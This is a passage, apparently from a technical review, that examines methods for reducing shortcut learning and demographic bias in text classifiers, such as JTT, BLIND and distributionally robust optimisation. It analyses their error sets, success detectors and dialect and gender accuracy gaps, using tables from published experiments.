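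The group in this calculation is usually a combination of an attribute and a class. A classifier that relies on dialect in the skewed tweet data misclassifies sad tweets in African-American English and happy tweets in Standard American English. If it misclassifies both equally often, each dialect makes up half of the error set, the same share as in the whole dataset. The mistakes then show which combinations of dialect and mood the model handles badly, but they give no information about dialect alone.

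Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, applied the same rule to a model that has learned little except the shortcut. They assume its prediction matches the shortcut with probability 1 − ε, so its error rate is ε on examples that fit the shortcut and 1 − ε on those that contradict it. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images contradict the shortcut. With ε = 0.02, these images make up about 72% of the mistakes. Their share falls to 50% at ε = 0.05 and 32% at ε = 0.1.

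Text classifiers may rely on a shortcut much less completely. If a tweet classifier used only dialect, it would recognise every tweet of a given class in one dialect and none in the other, a difference of 1 in recognition rate. Ravfogel and colleagues measured a difference of 0.45 on the most skewed version of their data, but they measured it after full training, when the classifier may already have come to rely less on the shortcut.

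### Why the shortcut may come first

Liu and colleagues built JTT on the observation that models tend to learn easy shortcuts first. Later theory explains when this should happen.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analysed a two-layer network in which every example is the sum of a sound feature, a shortcut feature and noise. Early in training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. The influence of each feature on its output grows in proportion to

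- sound feature: (examples in the class) × (strength of the feature)
- shortcut feature: (examples in the class that have it − examples in the other class that have it) × (strength of the feature)

Strength here means the squared length of the feature's vector. For 1,000 happy and 1,000 sad tweets in the 70% version, the first bracket is 1,000 and the second is 700 − 300 = 400, so dialect would have to be more than 2.5 times as strong as the wording to gain more influence. In the 80% version, the second bracket is 600, and dialect would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. With balanced data, the second bracket is zero, so dialect gains no influence.

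Yang and colleagues proved that the network's output nearly separates majority from minority examples during this phase, provided that the majority is much larger and the shortcut is strong. But JTT uses only whether the prediction is right, so it misses minority examples whose score for the true class is low but just high enough to make the prediction correct. Yang and colleagues found that methods based on mistakes often take minority examples for majority ones. These methods then have to give a large weight to the few minority examples they find, which can strengthen any milder shortcut those examples share.

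Minority examples also differ from one another. In the mathematical model of *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), how the network's fit to a minority example changes depends on that example's mix of shortcut and sound features. A sad tweet in African-American English full of plainly sad words may never enter the error set. This does little harm in itself, since the model already classifies the tweet correctly, but the error set then represents only the harder part of the group.

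LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs match. This interaction is the sound feature. Neither input is informative alone, much as "not" and "bad" have to be read together. A third input is a shortcut that gives the right label except in a minority share λ of the examples. They proved that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. If λ is far below 1/log d, where d is the number of inputs, the shortcut then hinders learning of the sound feature. Even after about as much training as the network would need to learn the task without a shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, so the mistakes and the minority are almost the same set.

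With larger minorities, the network in their simulations eventually learned the sound feature as well, without forgetting the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they derived a growth rate for the sound feature from a simplified model with one neuron:

2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

The rate is about 0.40 for a 10% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority. The period in which mistakes reveal minority membership would therefore last over four times as long for the rarer group. JTT has to stop training its first model within that period.

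These proofs concern small networks that start from random weights. BERT already has features for both dialect and sentiment when fine-tuning starts, so the order of learning could differ. The evidence for BERT is experimental. For example, Utama and colleagues found that early in fine-tuning, it relied on numbers added to the input.

### Whether every simple feature is a shortcut

BLIND treats predictable success as a sign of a shallow decision and gives those examples less weight. This is justified only under a further assumption, that the simple feature behind the decision is unsound. To support this assumption, Orgad and Belinkov cite *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), which argues that in complex language tasks every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious.

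Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. With two classes, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning. Gardner and colleagues attribute the correlation to the way people choose words. In their model of data collection, a writer who thinks of a negative review containing "amazing" discards it with probability r. Positive reviews then make up 1/(2 − r) of those containing the word, or 67% at r = 0.5, and collecting more data in the same way does not return this share to 50%.

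BLIND comes close to imposing the competency condition on its training data. Suppose the detector cannot tell apart 100 reviews containing "amazing", 95 of which are positive. At γ = 1, the 95 positive reviews and the five negative ones get equal total weight, as with dialect in the skewed tweets, so the word no longer predicts either label. BLIND therefore discounts good evidence along with bad. Whether that is a fault depends largely on whether Gardner and colleagues are right about the competency condition.

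They write that exploiting the link between "amazing" and praise is useful when the aim is to classify reviews accurately, but that the link becomes a "red herring" when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. Organisations that use sentiment classifiers or toxicity filters mostly want accurate classification, so this argument supports BLIND less than the citation suggests.

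In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) object that the word "spurious" covers two kinds of feature. They distinguish them by how likely replacing a feature is to change the label (its probability of necessity) and how likely adding it to another text is to produce the label (its probability of sufficiency). A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because even a perfect reader needs it but can't determine the label from it alone. When Joshi and colleagues removed features of this second kind from a model's representations, performance fell considerably.

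By this test, dialect is irrelevant to a tweet's mood, since rewriting the tweet in another dialect should not change its mood. It is harder to say whether the names of identity groups are irrelevant to the toxicity of online comments. "They should be banned from the country" is abusive if "they" refers to Muslims but harmless if it refers to plastic bags, so a toxicity classifier that ignored such words would miss some abuse.

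Eisenstein (2022) replied to Gardner and colleagues in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using the example sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does. Other reviewers may dislike pizza, but hardly any would use "amazing" as a criticism. Eisenstein also showed that, in a simple grammar of such sentences, every word is uninformative only if negation appears in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Real text almost never meets that condition. A feature must therefore correlate with the label to be a harmful shortcut, but correlation alone doesn't make it one. Distinguishing harmful shortcuts from legitimate correlations takes knowledge of the subject, which the success detector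 lacks.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead a model but argue against trying to remove every such correlation. Their toy dataset has two positive texts, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative ones, "very bad" and "not good". Each word appears equally often with each label, yet a model can memorise the word pairs and then misread "not very good". Removing all such correlations would require balancing pairs, then triples, and so on up to the length of the longest text, which would leave nothing to learn. They also consider some simple correlations valuable, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, because a reader needs default knowledge when the context leaves a question open.

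Their argument casts doubt on BLIND's use of the word "simple". The success detector is a single linear layer, but so is the output layer that makes the prediction, and both take the same vector as input. A good encoder represents "not bad" in a way that lets a linear layer classify it as praise. The detector may therefore be able to predict success because the encoder has captured the text's meaning, rather than because the model has taken a shortcut.

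A partial defence of BLIND is that it keeps the feature in the data and gives more weight to the texts in which the feature points to the wrong label. In the example, the five negative reviews with "amazing" get more weight, and these are the texts from which a model can learn about negation and sarcasm. But the model then learns less from the other 95, which are much more like the reviews it will usually classify.

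### Identical data, different shortcuts

Both methods also face a more basic difficulty. Two datasets might reduce professional profiles to keywords, with "maternity" common among the nurses in both. In one, the word refers to the ward where they worked, which is a sound reason to predict "nurse". In the other, it refers to leave they took, so it mainly indicates that they are women. If the keywords and occupations are the same in both datasets, a method that uses nothing else must treat them the same way and will be wrong on one of them. Full sentences would distinguish a ward from leave, but the correlation with the label still would not show which is a legitimate reason for the prediction.

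Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, gave this argument a mathematical form. They assume that data come from several environments, such as different times or places. A feature is invariant if it directly causes the label, so that its relationship to the label stays the same everywhere, and spurious if it does not. In their example, a label has two possible values and so do two features. The first feature matches the label in 75% of cases and the second in 85%. There are two ways to generate these data:

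- The first feature causes the label and matches it 75% of the time in both environments. The second matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- The second feature causes the label and matches it 85% of the time in both environments. The first matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

When the two environments are pooled without a record of each example's source, each combination of features and label is as common under one process as under the other. Lin and colleagues proved that for any such pooled data that include spurious features, there is another process that produces the same data but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

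They also tested the example on coloured digits. In one dataset the label depends on shape and colour is the shortcut, and in the other the roles are reversed. The shortcut matches the label in only 10% of the test data. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses a standard model to infer the environments, then looks for features that work in all of them. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) receives the true environments.

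| Method | Test accuracy, colour is the shortcut | Test accuracy, shape is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, given the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the sound feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL did well when the easier pattern was the wrong one and badly when it was the right one. Only IRM, which had extra information, did well on both datasets.

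Lin and colleagues' own method divides the data using side information, such as the time or place of collection, instead of environments. They proved that the method finds the invariant features under two main conditions, and that it fails if either is violated. First, once the invariant features are known, the division must provide no further information about the label. Second, each spurious feature's relationship to the label must change across at least one division.

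Divisions based on the labels break the first condition. An error set is an example, because with two classes, the label can be worked out from the model's prediction and whether it was a mistake. These conditions do not apply directly to JTT because it does not search for invariant features, but the general impossibility result applies to any method that uses only texts and labels.

Such a method can succeed only by making an assumption about which features are bad. JTT and BLIND both assume that the features a model learns easily are suspect. In practice, developers also give JTT outside information when they choose its settings with a group-labelled validation set, keeping the version that works best for the groups they care about. Orgad and Belinkov tuned BLIND without such a set, so their version depends more heavily on the assumption.

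### A guarantee for groups above a given size

Training can protect groups without identifying them or their shortcuts. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit. In CVaR DRO, this is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up a fraction α of the data can have a higher average loss, so a model that keeps this loss low performs reasonably well on every such group, including groups nobody thought to check.

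Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proved a similar guarantee with a different limit, the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far a reweighting departs from the original data. For a group with share α, the average loss is at most the worst-case loss over all reweightings within a radius of

(1/α − 1)²

Developers need to know only the size of the smallest group they want to protect. The radius is 16 for a group of 20% and 81 for a group of 10%, so protecting smaller groups requires guarding against far more extreme reweightings. During training, the method ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and gives the others more weight the further their loss exceeds it.

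Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned about systems that retrain on their users' data. People who get poor results leave, so the next model has even less data from their group. To test DRO, they asked crowd workers to retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English using autocomplete. In simulations based on the workers' answers, DRO raised median satisfaction for the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. The figures for the Standard American English group fell slightly.

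For classification, the guarantee can be very weak. The model in the two-group example makes 85 mistakes on 1,000 examples. If each mistake has a loss of 1 and each correct prediction a loss of 0, the worst 100 examples are those 85 mistakes and 15 correct predictions. CVaR DRO then guarantees only that no group of 100 has an error rate above 85%, although the minority's actual rate is 40%. To guarantee a rate of at most 20%, the model could make only 20 mistakes in total. Graded losses such as cross-entropy contain more information than this 0-or-1 loss. Hashimoto and colleagues expect their bound to be tight when people in the same group have similar losses, and loose when a group that does well on average includes a few people with very high losses.

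JTT has no comparable guarantee, although Liu and colleagues found that it performed better than CVaR DRO on the worst-off groups in their experiments. With all these methods, the examples with the highest losses may not belong to any disadvantaged community. Wang and colleagues warn that the "least advantaged group" in a classification task may consist mainly of misclassified examples, and that improving results for these examples can make a model very sensitive to outliers. For the same reason, Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the groups it protects may differ from those that have suffered discrimination.

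## Inspection: which examples the methods pick out

Benchmark datasets come with group labels that JTT and BLIND do not use in training, so researchers can check afterwards which examples the methods emphasised. On text, much of the emphasis falls on the rarer class or on hard examples in general, although in theory it should fall mostly on examples that contradict a shortcut.

### Precision, recall and enrichment

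Liu and colleagues compared JTT's error set with the training data's group labels. For each dataset, they calculated three figures for the worst group, the one on which standard training had the lowest test accuracy.

- Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group.
- Recall is the share of the worst group that is in the error set. This is the same as the first model's error rate on that group.
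- Enrichment is precision divided by the group's share of the training data. At a value of 1, the group is no more common among the mistakes than in the data as a whole.

In the earlier case with 1,000 training examples, 40 of the 85 mistakes were on the 100 minority examples, so precision was 47%, recall 40% and enrichment 4.7. Dividing recall by enrichment gives the error set's share of the data, here 8.5%. The last column of the table uses the same calculation. CelebA, the one new dataset, consists of celebrity portraits that a model classifies as blond or not blond, with gender as the shortcut.

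| Dataset | Worst group | Share of data | Precision | Recall | Enrichment | Size of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 2.2 | about 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 8.6 | about 11% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 15.9 | about 5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 10.4 | about 9% |

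The worst group is over-represented in every error set, and each set contains most of that group's examples. But precision is low, especially on text. About 98% of the MultiNLI error set and 92% of the CivilComments error set come from other groups.

### CivilComments: identity groups or the rarer class

The full breakdown for CivilComments casts doubt on whether JTT found identity groups at all.

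| Identity mentioned | Enrichment, toxic | Enrichment, non-toxic | Standard model's accuracy, toxic | Standard model's accuracy, non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 8.58 | 0.03 | 57.4% | 96.3% |
| Muslim | 8.58 | 0.05 | 62.1% | 89.4% |
| Other religion | 8.56 | 0.04 | 62.9% | 93.4% |
| Female | 8.49 | 0.05 | 64.7% | 94.7% |
| Male | 8.48 | 0.06 | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| White | 8.49 | 0.09 | 68.6% | 84.7% |
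| LGBTQ | 8.58 | 0.07 | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Black | 8.53 | 0.07 | 74.6% | 74.6% |

Every toxic group is about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and every non-toxic group is less than a tenth as common. The identity makes almost no difference to either rate. The error set contains 11.3% of the training data, which is also the share of comments that are toxic. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, counted 30,515 toxic comments among 269,038 comments.

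JTT's first model labelled almost every comment non-toxic. It misclassified 96% to 97% of the toxic comments in each identity group and about 1% or less of the non-toxic ones. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic, whatever its text, would beat the model on all three measures for the worst group. Its error set would be exactly the toxic comments, so its recall would be 100%, its enrichment 8.8 and its precision about 8.0%.

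This is probably due to how BERT was trained. Two epochs of plain stochastic gradient descent with a very small step size may teach it little more than that "non-toxic" is usually the right answer.

JTT leaves nearly all non-toxic comments that mention an identity at their original weight, even though these are the examples that contradict the shortcut. For instance, the standard model wrongly flagged about a quarter of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people, but the error set contains fewer than 1% of such comments.

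JTT also leaves the correlation behind the shortcut in place. In the original data, 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of other comments. If the first model missed toxic comments at the same rate in both groups, as the size of the error set suggests, setting λ = 6 raises these shares to about 53% and 33%. The odds of toxicity are still 2.3 times as high for comments that mention an identity.

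JTT can still raise worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, because the groups with the lowest accuracy under standard training are mostly groups of toxic comments. But it does this largely by rebalancing the classes, which developers can do directly from the task labels. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing does about as well on this benchmark as group DRO.

A more elaborate way of inferring groups led to a similar split. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) used a faster version of EIIL on CivilComments because the dataset is large. The two inferred environments were the comments that a standard model got wrong and those it got right.

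### MultiNLI: a shortcut among ordinary mistakes

MultiNLI's three classes are equally common, so class imbalance cannot explain the makeup of its error set. Multiplying a group's enrichment by the fraction of training examples in the error set gives the first model's error rate on that group.

| Group | Enrichment | First model's error rate | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, negation | 2.20 | 67% | 2% |
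| Contradiction, no negation | 1.35 | 41% | 38% |
| Entailment, negation | 1.14 | 35% | 1% |
| Neutral, no negation | 1.07 | 33% | 35% |
| Entailment, no negation | 0.73 | 22% | 24% |
| Contradiction, negation | 0.19 | 6% | 1% |

These error rates fit the negation shortcut well, so the mistakes do contain information about it. The first model misclassified 6% of contradictions with a negation word and 41% of those without one. It misclassified neutral pairs more often when they contained a negation word, since the shortcut gives the wrong answer for those pairs.

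The enrichment is small, however, because negation words are rare and the first model makes many other mistakes. Pairs in which a negation word points to the wrong answer make up only about 3% of the error set. With λ = 6, the worst group's share of the training data rises from 1.0% to about 1.7%, whereas six groups of equal size would each have 16.7%. The share of the smallest group, entailment pairs with a negation word, barely rises.

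### Changing the error set by hand

Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the error set matter by editing it for an image task, where the groups are easier to separate. When they replaced each image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The mix of groups therefore seems to matter much more than the particular images.

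Removing waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, although these images fit the shortcut and, on the usual account of JTT, should not be needed. The first model often misclassified them, giving them an enrichment of 2.4. Liu and colleagues suggest class imbalance as the reason, as waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images.

In another test, they used the true group labels to up-weight all the images that contradict the shortcut, and only those. This should be an ideal version of what JTT attempts, yet worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, where JTT reached 81.1%. So emphasising the rarer class is part of how JTT works even where the shortcut is strong. A rare class can also harm a disadvantaged group, but correcting for it can be done without using a model's mistakes.

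### Mistakes on new examples

JTT collects mistakes from its first model's training data. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) looked at mistakes on held-out examples instead. They selected up to 500 examples with the highest loss and used them to adjust only the output layer of a trained model.

On CivilComments, toxic comments that mention an identity made up 7% of the held-out data and 51% of the selection. Picking toxic comments at random would have produced a higher share, because about 58% of all toxic comments mention an identity. Selecting with an early-stopped model produced a share of 37%.

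MultiNLI better supports the reasoning behind JTT, because early mistakes were far more informative than late ones. Entailment and neutral pairs with a negation word made up 2% of the held-out data, 4% of the examples selected with a fully trained model, and 20% of those selected with an early-stopped one.

JTT assumes that the early model does worst on the groups that need help. On CivilComments, however, LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as training went on. Liu and colleagues' first model nevertheless missed almost every toxic comment, perhaps because they used a different optimiser from LaBonte and colleagues, who used AdamW. Whatever the reason, stopping early does not reliably isolate a shortcut.

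LaBonte and colleagues also found that the selected mistakes were very hard to learn. After adjustment, the model classified about 1% or less of them correctly on both text datasets, compared with roughly 90% of randomly selected examples. They concluded that a model cannot fit these mistakes without changing its encoder. JTT retrains the encoder, so this limit does not apply to it. But the result suggests that the worst mistakes include many examples that are unusually difficult or have doubtful labels.

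*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) introduced a method for finding clusters of similar examples on which a model often fails. Within the toxic class of CivilComments, it found a cluster consisting mostly of comments with a positive attitude towards minority groups, which the model tended to treat as non-toxic. One begins by praising the Kingdom of Hawai'i for its diversity. The researchers still consider some of these comments offensive. The misleading feature seems to be a friendly tone, so up-weighting the mistakes could teach the model to rely on it less. Where raters mislabelled harmless praise as toxic, up-weighting would teach the model to flag such praise.

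### What BLIND's success detector recognises

BLIND has no error set, so Orgad and Belinkov examined its success detector. They tested it with BERT and with DeBERTa, a later language model. The table compares the detector's accuracy with that of the main model it monitored.

| Language model and task | Main model's accuracy | Success detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 76.1% | 76% |
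| BERT, occupation | 82.6% | 85% |
| DeBERTa, sentiment | 78.2% | 81% |
| DeBERTa, occupation | 83.5% | 86% |

A detector that always predicted that the main model was right would have the same accuracy as the main model. The actual detector was at most about three percentage points more accurate than that, and on sentiment with BERT it was no more accurate. Most of the detector's accuracy, which Orgad and Belinkov describe as non-trivial, comes from the main model usually being right.

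They also found that the detector was well calibrated, with an average difference of about 0.03 between its predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. Calibration is useful because BLIND turns the probabilities directly into weights. It doesn't show that the detector can distinguish between texts, because a detector that gave every tweet a 0.76 probability of success would also be well calibrated.

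Orgad and Belinkov counted an example as penalised if the detector gave the actual outcome a probability above 0.5. By this measure, BERT's detector penalised nearly all successes but only a minority of failures. On sentiment, it would predict failure for about 100 out of 1,000 tweets, and the main model would be wrong on about 53 of those. That 53% failure rate is about twice the overall rate of 24%, so the detector's predictions carry some information about individual tweets, even though it misses most failures.

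The 0.5 threshold also hides differences in weight. At γ = 2, a success that the detector predicted with probability 0.6 has a weight of 0.16, while one it predicted with probability 0.95 has a weight of 0.0025. Both count as penalised, but the first has 64 times as much influence on training. A detector that rarely predicts failure can therefore still shift a lot of weight from one kind of text to another.

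Orgad and Belinkov argue that the correctly classified examples that BLIND gives less weight are easier and may contain more bias, and that BLIND keeps the model from over-fitting to them. But ordinary focal loss also gives less weight to easy examples, and it needs no detector.

Orgad and Belinkov mention focal loss as earlier work but did not compare BLIND with it. Their control model, whose detector was trained on random labels, tests whether any disturbance of the weights would be enough, but not whether down-weighting easy examples would be. It is therefore unclear what the success detector adds. It would help to compare BLIND with plain focal loss at a similar overall accuracy, and with a version of BLIND whose detector gives every example the same probability of success.

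### Whether the detector follows demographics

Orgad and Belinkov compared the success detector with one that predicts gender or dialect from the same representations. The two detectors penalised many of the same successes of the main model, and Orgad and Belinkov took this overlap as a sign that those examples are important for debiasing. Their figures also allow a stricter test of whether the success detector picks out texts that reveal demographics. If it does, the demographic detector should penalise those texts more often than others.

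| Task and main model's result (BERT) | Penalised by the demographic detector, all examples | Penalised by the demographic detector, among those the success detector penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, right | 73% | 73% |
| Sentiment, wrong | 70% | 68% |
| Occupation, right | 92% | 92% |
| Occupation, wrong | 98% | 97% |

The two columns are almost identical, and the DeBERTa figures are similarly close. The detectors overlap about as much as two unrelated detectors would, so once we know whether the main model was right, a penalty from the success detector gives almost no information about how easy it is to infer the person's gender or dialect. The occupation figures could not have differed much, because the demographic detector penalises nearly every biography, but the sentiment figures could have.

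Orgad and Belinkov also report that both detectors down-weighted women and men equally, and the two dialects equally. The dialect shortcut harms particular combinations of dialect and mood, so equal down-weighting of the dialects does not count against BLIND. Orgad and Belinkov give no breakdown by combination, so there is no equivalent of JTT's enrichment figures.

### Probing the representations

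Another way to inspect a debiased model is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts gender or dialect from the frozen model's representations, much as Elazar and Goldberg did with tweets. Because a probe can partly memorise its data, its accuracy alone can be misleading. Orgad and Belinkov therefore measured how quickly the probe learns.

The probe first trains on 2% of the examples and predicts the labels of the next batch. It then trains on that batch too, and repeats this until it has covered all the data. Encoding each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave the correct label. The compression score is the number of bits random guessing would need, which is one per label for two groups, divided by the probe's total. A score near 1 means the probe gained almost nothing from the representations, and higher scores mean the information is easier to extract.

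With BERT, compression tended to fall as γ increased under both BLIND and DFL-demog, though not at every step. The BLIND result is the most direct evidence that the method affects demographic information even though no one specifies which attribute matters.

Mendelson and Belinkov found the opposite in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They probed models trained on sentence pairs for two known shortcuts, negation words and word overlap between the sentences. On MultiNLI, the compression score for word overlap was 1.9 for BERT before fine-tuning, 3.2 after standard training and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. Raising γ from 1 to 4 in debiased focal loss made the shortcut easier to extract.

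The same models relied less on word overlap in their predictions. On HANS pairs where overlap suggests the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 38.9% with standard training to as much as 75.3%. In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the shortcut tended to be easier to extract from the representations of more robust models. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models, so its exact size means little, but the results show that a model can keep a shortcut feature in its representations while relying on it less.

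Orgad and Belinkov suggest that the findings differ because the earlier methods modelled the biased features explicitly. This can explain only part of the difference, because Mendelson and Belinkov also tested weak learners that had no description of the shortcut. One of these, a very small version of BERT, produced the highest compression scores for word overlap on MultiNLI.

The kind of feature may matter more. A model has to represent negation and word overlap to judge sentence pairs correctly, so learning to handle them better could make them easier to extract from its representations. But it does not need a person's gender to recognise an occupation, or a writer's dialect to recognise a mood.

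BLIND's result also has a less favourable explanation. High values of γ reduce the main model's accuracy too, and a model that learns less from its task may end up with less accessible information of every kind. Probing for a neutral property, such as text length, would test this. Mendelson and Belinkov ran similar checks on nine linguistic properties and found that debiasing changed the results very little, but Orgad and Belinkov report no such checks for BLIND.

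## Experiments on dialect and gender gaps

Testing whether BLIND makes a classifier fairer requires comparing the gaps between groups with and without it. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Debiasing NLP Models Without Demographic Information*, made this comparison for BERT and DeBERTa on two tasks, predicting the mood of tweets and the occupations in biographies. In 2023 they published a final version with some new settings and more rival methods. They call BLIND "competitive with other methods that require demographic information", which is true on only some metrics.

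### Data and rival methods

The sentiment task uses 100,000 tweets from the 70% version of the dialect data, in which the researchers created the link between dialect and sentiment. The biographies keep their natural gender imbalance. Both tasks use 65% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. The validation and test sets contain equal numbers from both groups within each class, so relying on dialect or gender doesn't improve a model's accuracy on them.

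Orgad and Belinkov trained each model five times for up to ten epochs and kept the epoch with the best validation accuracy. Each run used a different random seed, which also changed the data split.

They picked JTT's settings so that its accuracy was close to BLIND's, trying four to six copies of each mistake and a first model trained for one or two epochs. On the tweets they also tested FairBatch, which uses demographic labels to decide how often each group appears in the training batches. They ran three versions with very similar results, and the table includes only the most accurate one. The TPR gaps are root mean squares over the classes.

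| Method | Uses demographic labels | BERT accuracy | BERT TPR gap | DeBERTa accuracy | DeBERTa TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 0.779 | 0.267 | 0.775 | 0.270 |
| BLIND | No | 0.761 | 0.240 | 0.782 | 0.243 |
| JTT | No | 0.767 | 0.194 | 0.770 | 0.185 |
| FairBatch | Yes | 0.765 | 0.210 | 0.768 | 0.210 |
| INLP | Yes | 0.756 | 0.196 | 0.633 | 0.086 |
| RLACE | Yes | 0.735 | 0.142 | 0.748 | 0.168 |
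| DFL-demog | Yes | 0.762 | 0.124 | 0.766 | 0.177 |

### Dialect gaps in sentiment classification

With BERT, BLIND reduced the dialect gap by about a tenth, JTT by more than a quarter and DFL-demog by more than half. BLIND's reduction of 0.027 is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.02 for both BLIND and standard training. JTT's reduction of 0.073 is much larger. JTT also left a smaller gap than FairBatch with both language models, at about the same accuracy, although JTT, unlike FairBatch, doesn't use demographic labels.

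INLP's gap of 0.086 on DeBERTa, apparently the best result in the table, came with an average accuracy of 63.3% and a standard deviation of 16 points. Some runs must have been close to random guessing, which produces a small gap because it treats both dialects alike.

It is not clear why JTT did so much better than BLIND on data with such an obvious shortcut. One possible reason is that JTT collects its mistakes after one or two epochs, while BLIND keeps recalculating its weights throughout training. As the main model starts to memorise the training tweets, it gets nearly all of them right, and BLIND's success detector has few failures left to learn from.

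The independence score should be zero for a model that ignores dialect, because half of each dialect's test tweets are happy and the model would answer "happy" equally often for both. For BERT, the score was 0.045 with standard training, 0.030 with BLIND, 0.016 with JTT and 0.000 with DFL-demog. The score is roughly proportional to the square of the difference in how often the model answers "happy" for the two dialects, so BLIND's reduction of a third means that this difference fell by only about a fifth.

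DFL-demog seems to have completely removed the shortcut linking dialect to mood, yet it still has a TPR gap of 0.124. If the model predicts "happy" equally often for both dialects, the remaining gap must favour the same dialect in both moods, so the classifier is about 12 points more accurate for that dialect. The precision gaps fit this explanation. Their sum over the two moods rose from 0.189 with standard training to 0.233 with DFL-demog, and stayed at about 0.19 with BLIND and JTT.

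### Who gains when the gap shrinks

Orgad and Belinkov do not report the recognition rates behind their gaps, but for the tweets they can be worked out. Each mood has equal numbers of tweets in each dialect, so the accuracy for that mood lies midway between the rates for the two dialects, and the worse-served dialect is half a gap below it. Averaged over two equally common moods,

worse-served rate = accuracy − (sum of the two TPR gaps) / 4

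With standard training, BERT's accuracy was 0.779 and its two gaps added up to 0.472. A quarter of that sum is 0.118, so the worse-served rate is 0.779 − 0.118 = 0.661 and the better-served rate is 0.779 + 0.118 = 0.897. The better-served dialect can differ between moods.

| Method | BERT, better-served | BERT, worse-served | DeBERTa, better-served | DeBERTa, worse-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.7% | 66.1% | 89.6% | 65.5% |
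| BLIND | 86.2% | 66.0% | 88.1% | 68.3% |
| JTT | 84.4% | 69.1% | 83.9% | 70.1% |
| DFL-demog | 82.2% | 70.2% | 83.2% | 70.0% |

With BERT, BLIND did not help the worse-served tweets and narrowed the gap only by making the model 3.5 points worse on the others. JTT raised the worse-served rate by about 3 points with BERT and nearly 5 with DeBERTa, but lowered the better-served rate by more than 5 points with both models. DFL-demog, which uses demographic labels, raised the worse-served rate by only about one point more than JTT with BERT, and by no more than JTT with DeBERTa.

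BLIND looks better with DeBERTa, where the rate for the worse-served group rose by almost 3 points and overall accuracy did not fall, although this result is also the most open to doubt.

### A detector trained on random labels

To test how much BLIND's gains depend on predicting the classifier's success, Orgad and Belinkov trained a control model whose detector learned from random labels. Random labels contain no general pattern to learn, so the detector should predict probabilities near 0.5 and give all examples about the same weight. The control should then perform like standard training, and they found no statistically significant difference between the two.

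The averages in the paper's appendix are less reassuring:

| Measure | BERT, standard | BERT, control | BERT, BLIND | DeBERTa, standard | DeBERTa, control | DeBERTa, BLIND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.761 | 0.775 | 0.783 | 0.782 |
| TPR gap | 0.267 | 0.253 | 0.240 | 0.270 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Precision gaps, summed | 0.189 | 0.175 | 0.190 | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.200 |
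| Independence | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Separation | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Sufficiency | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.022 |

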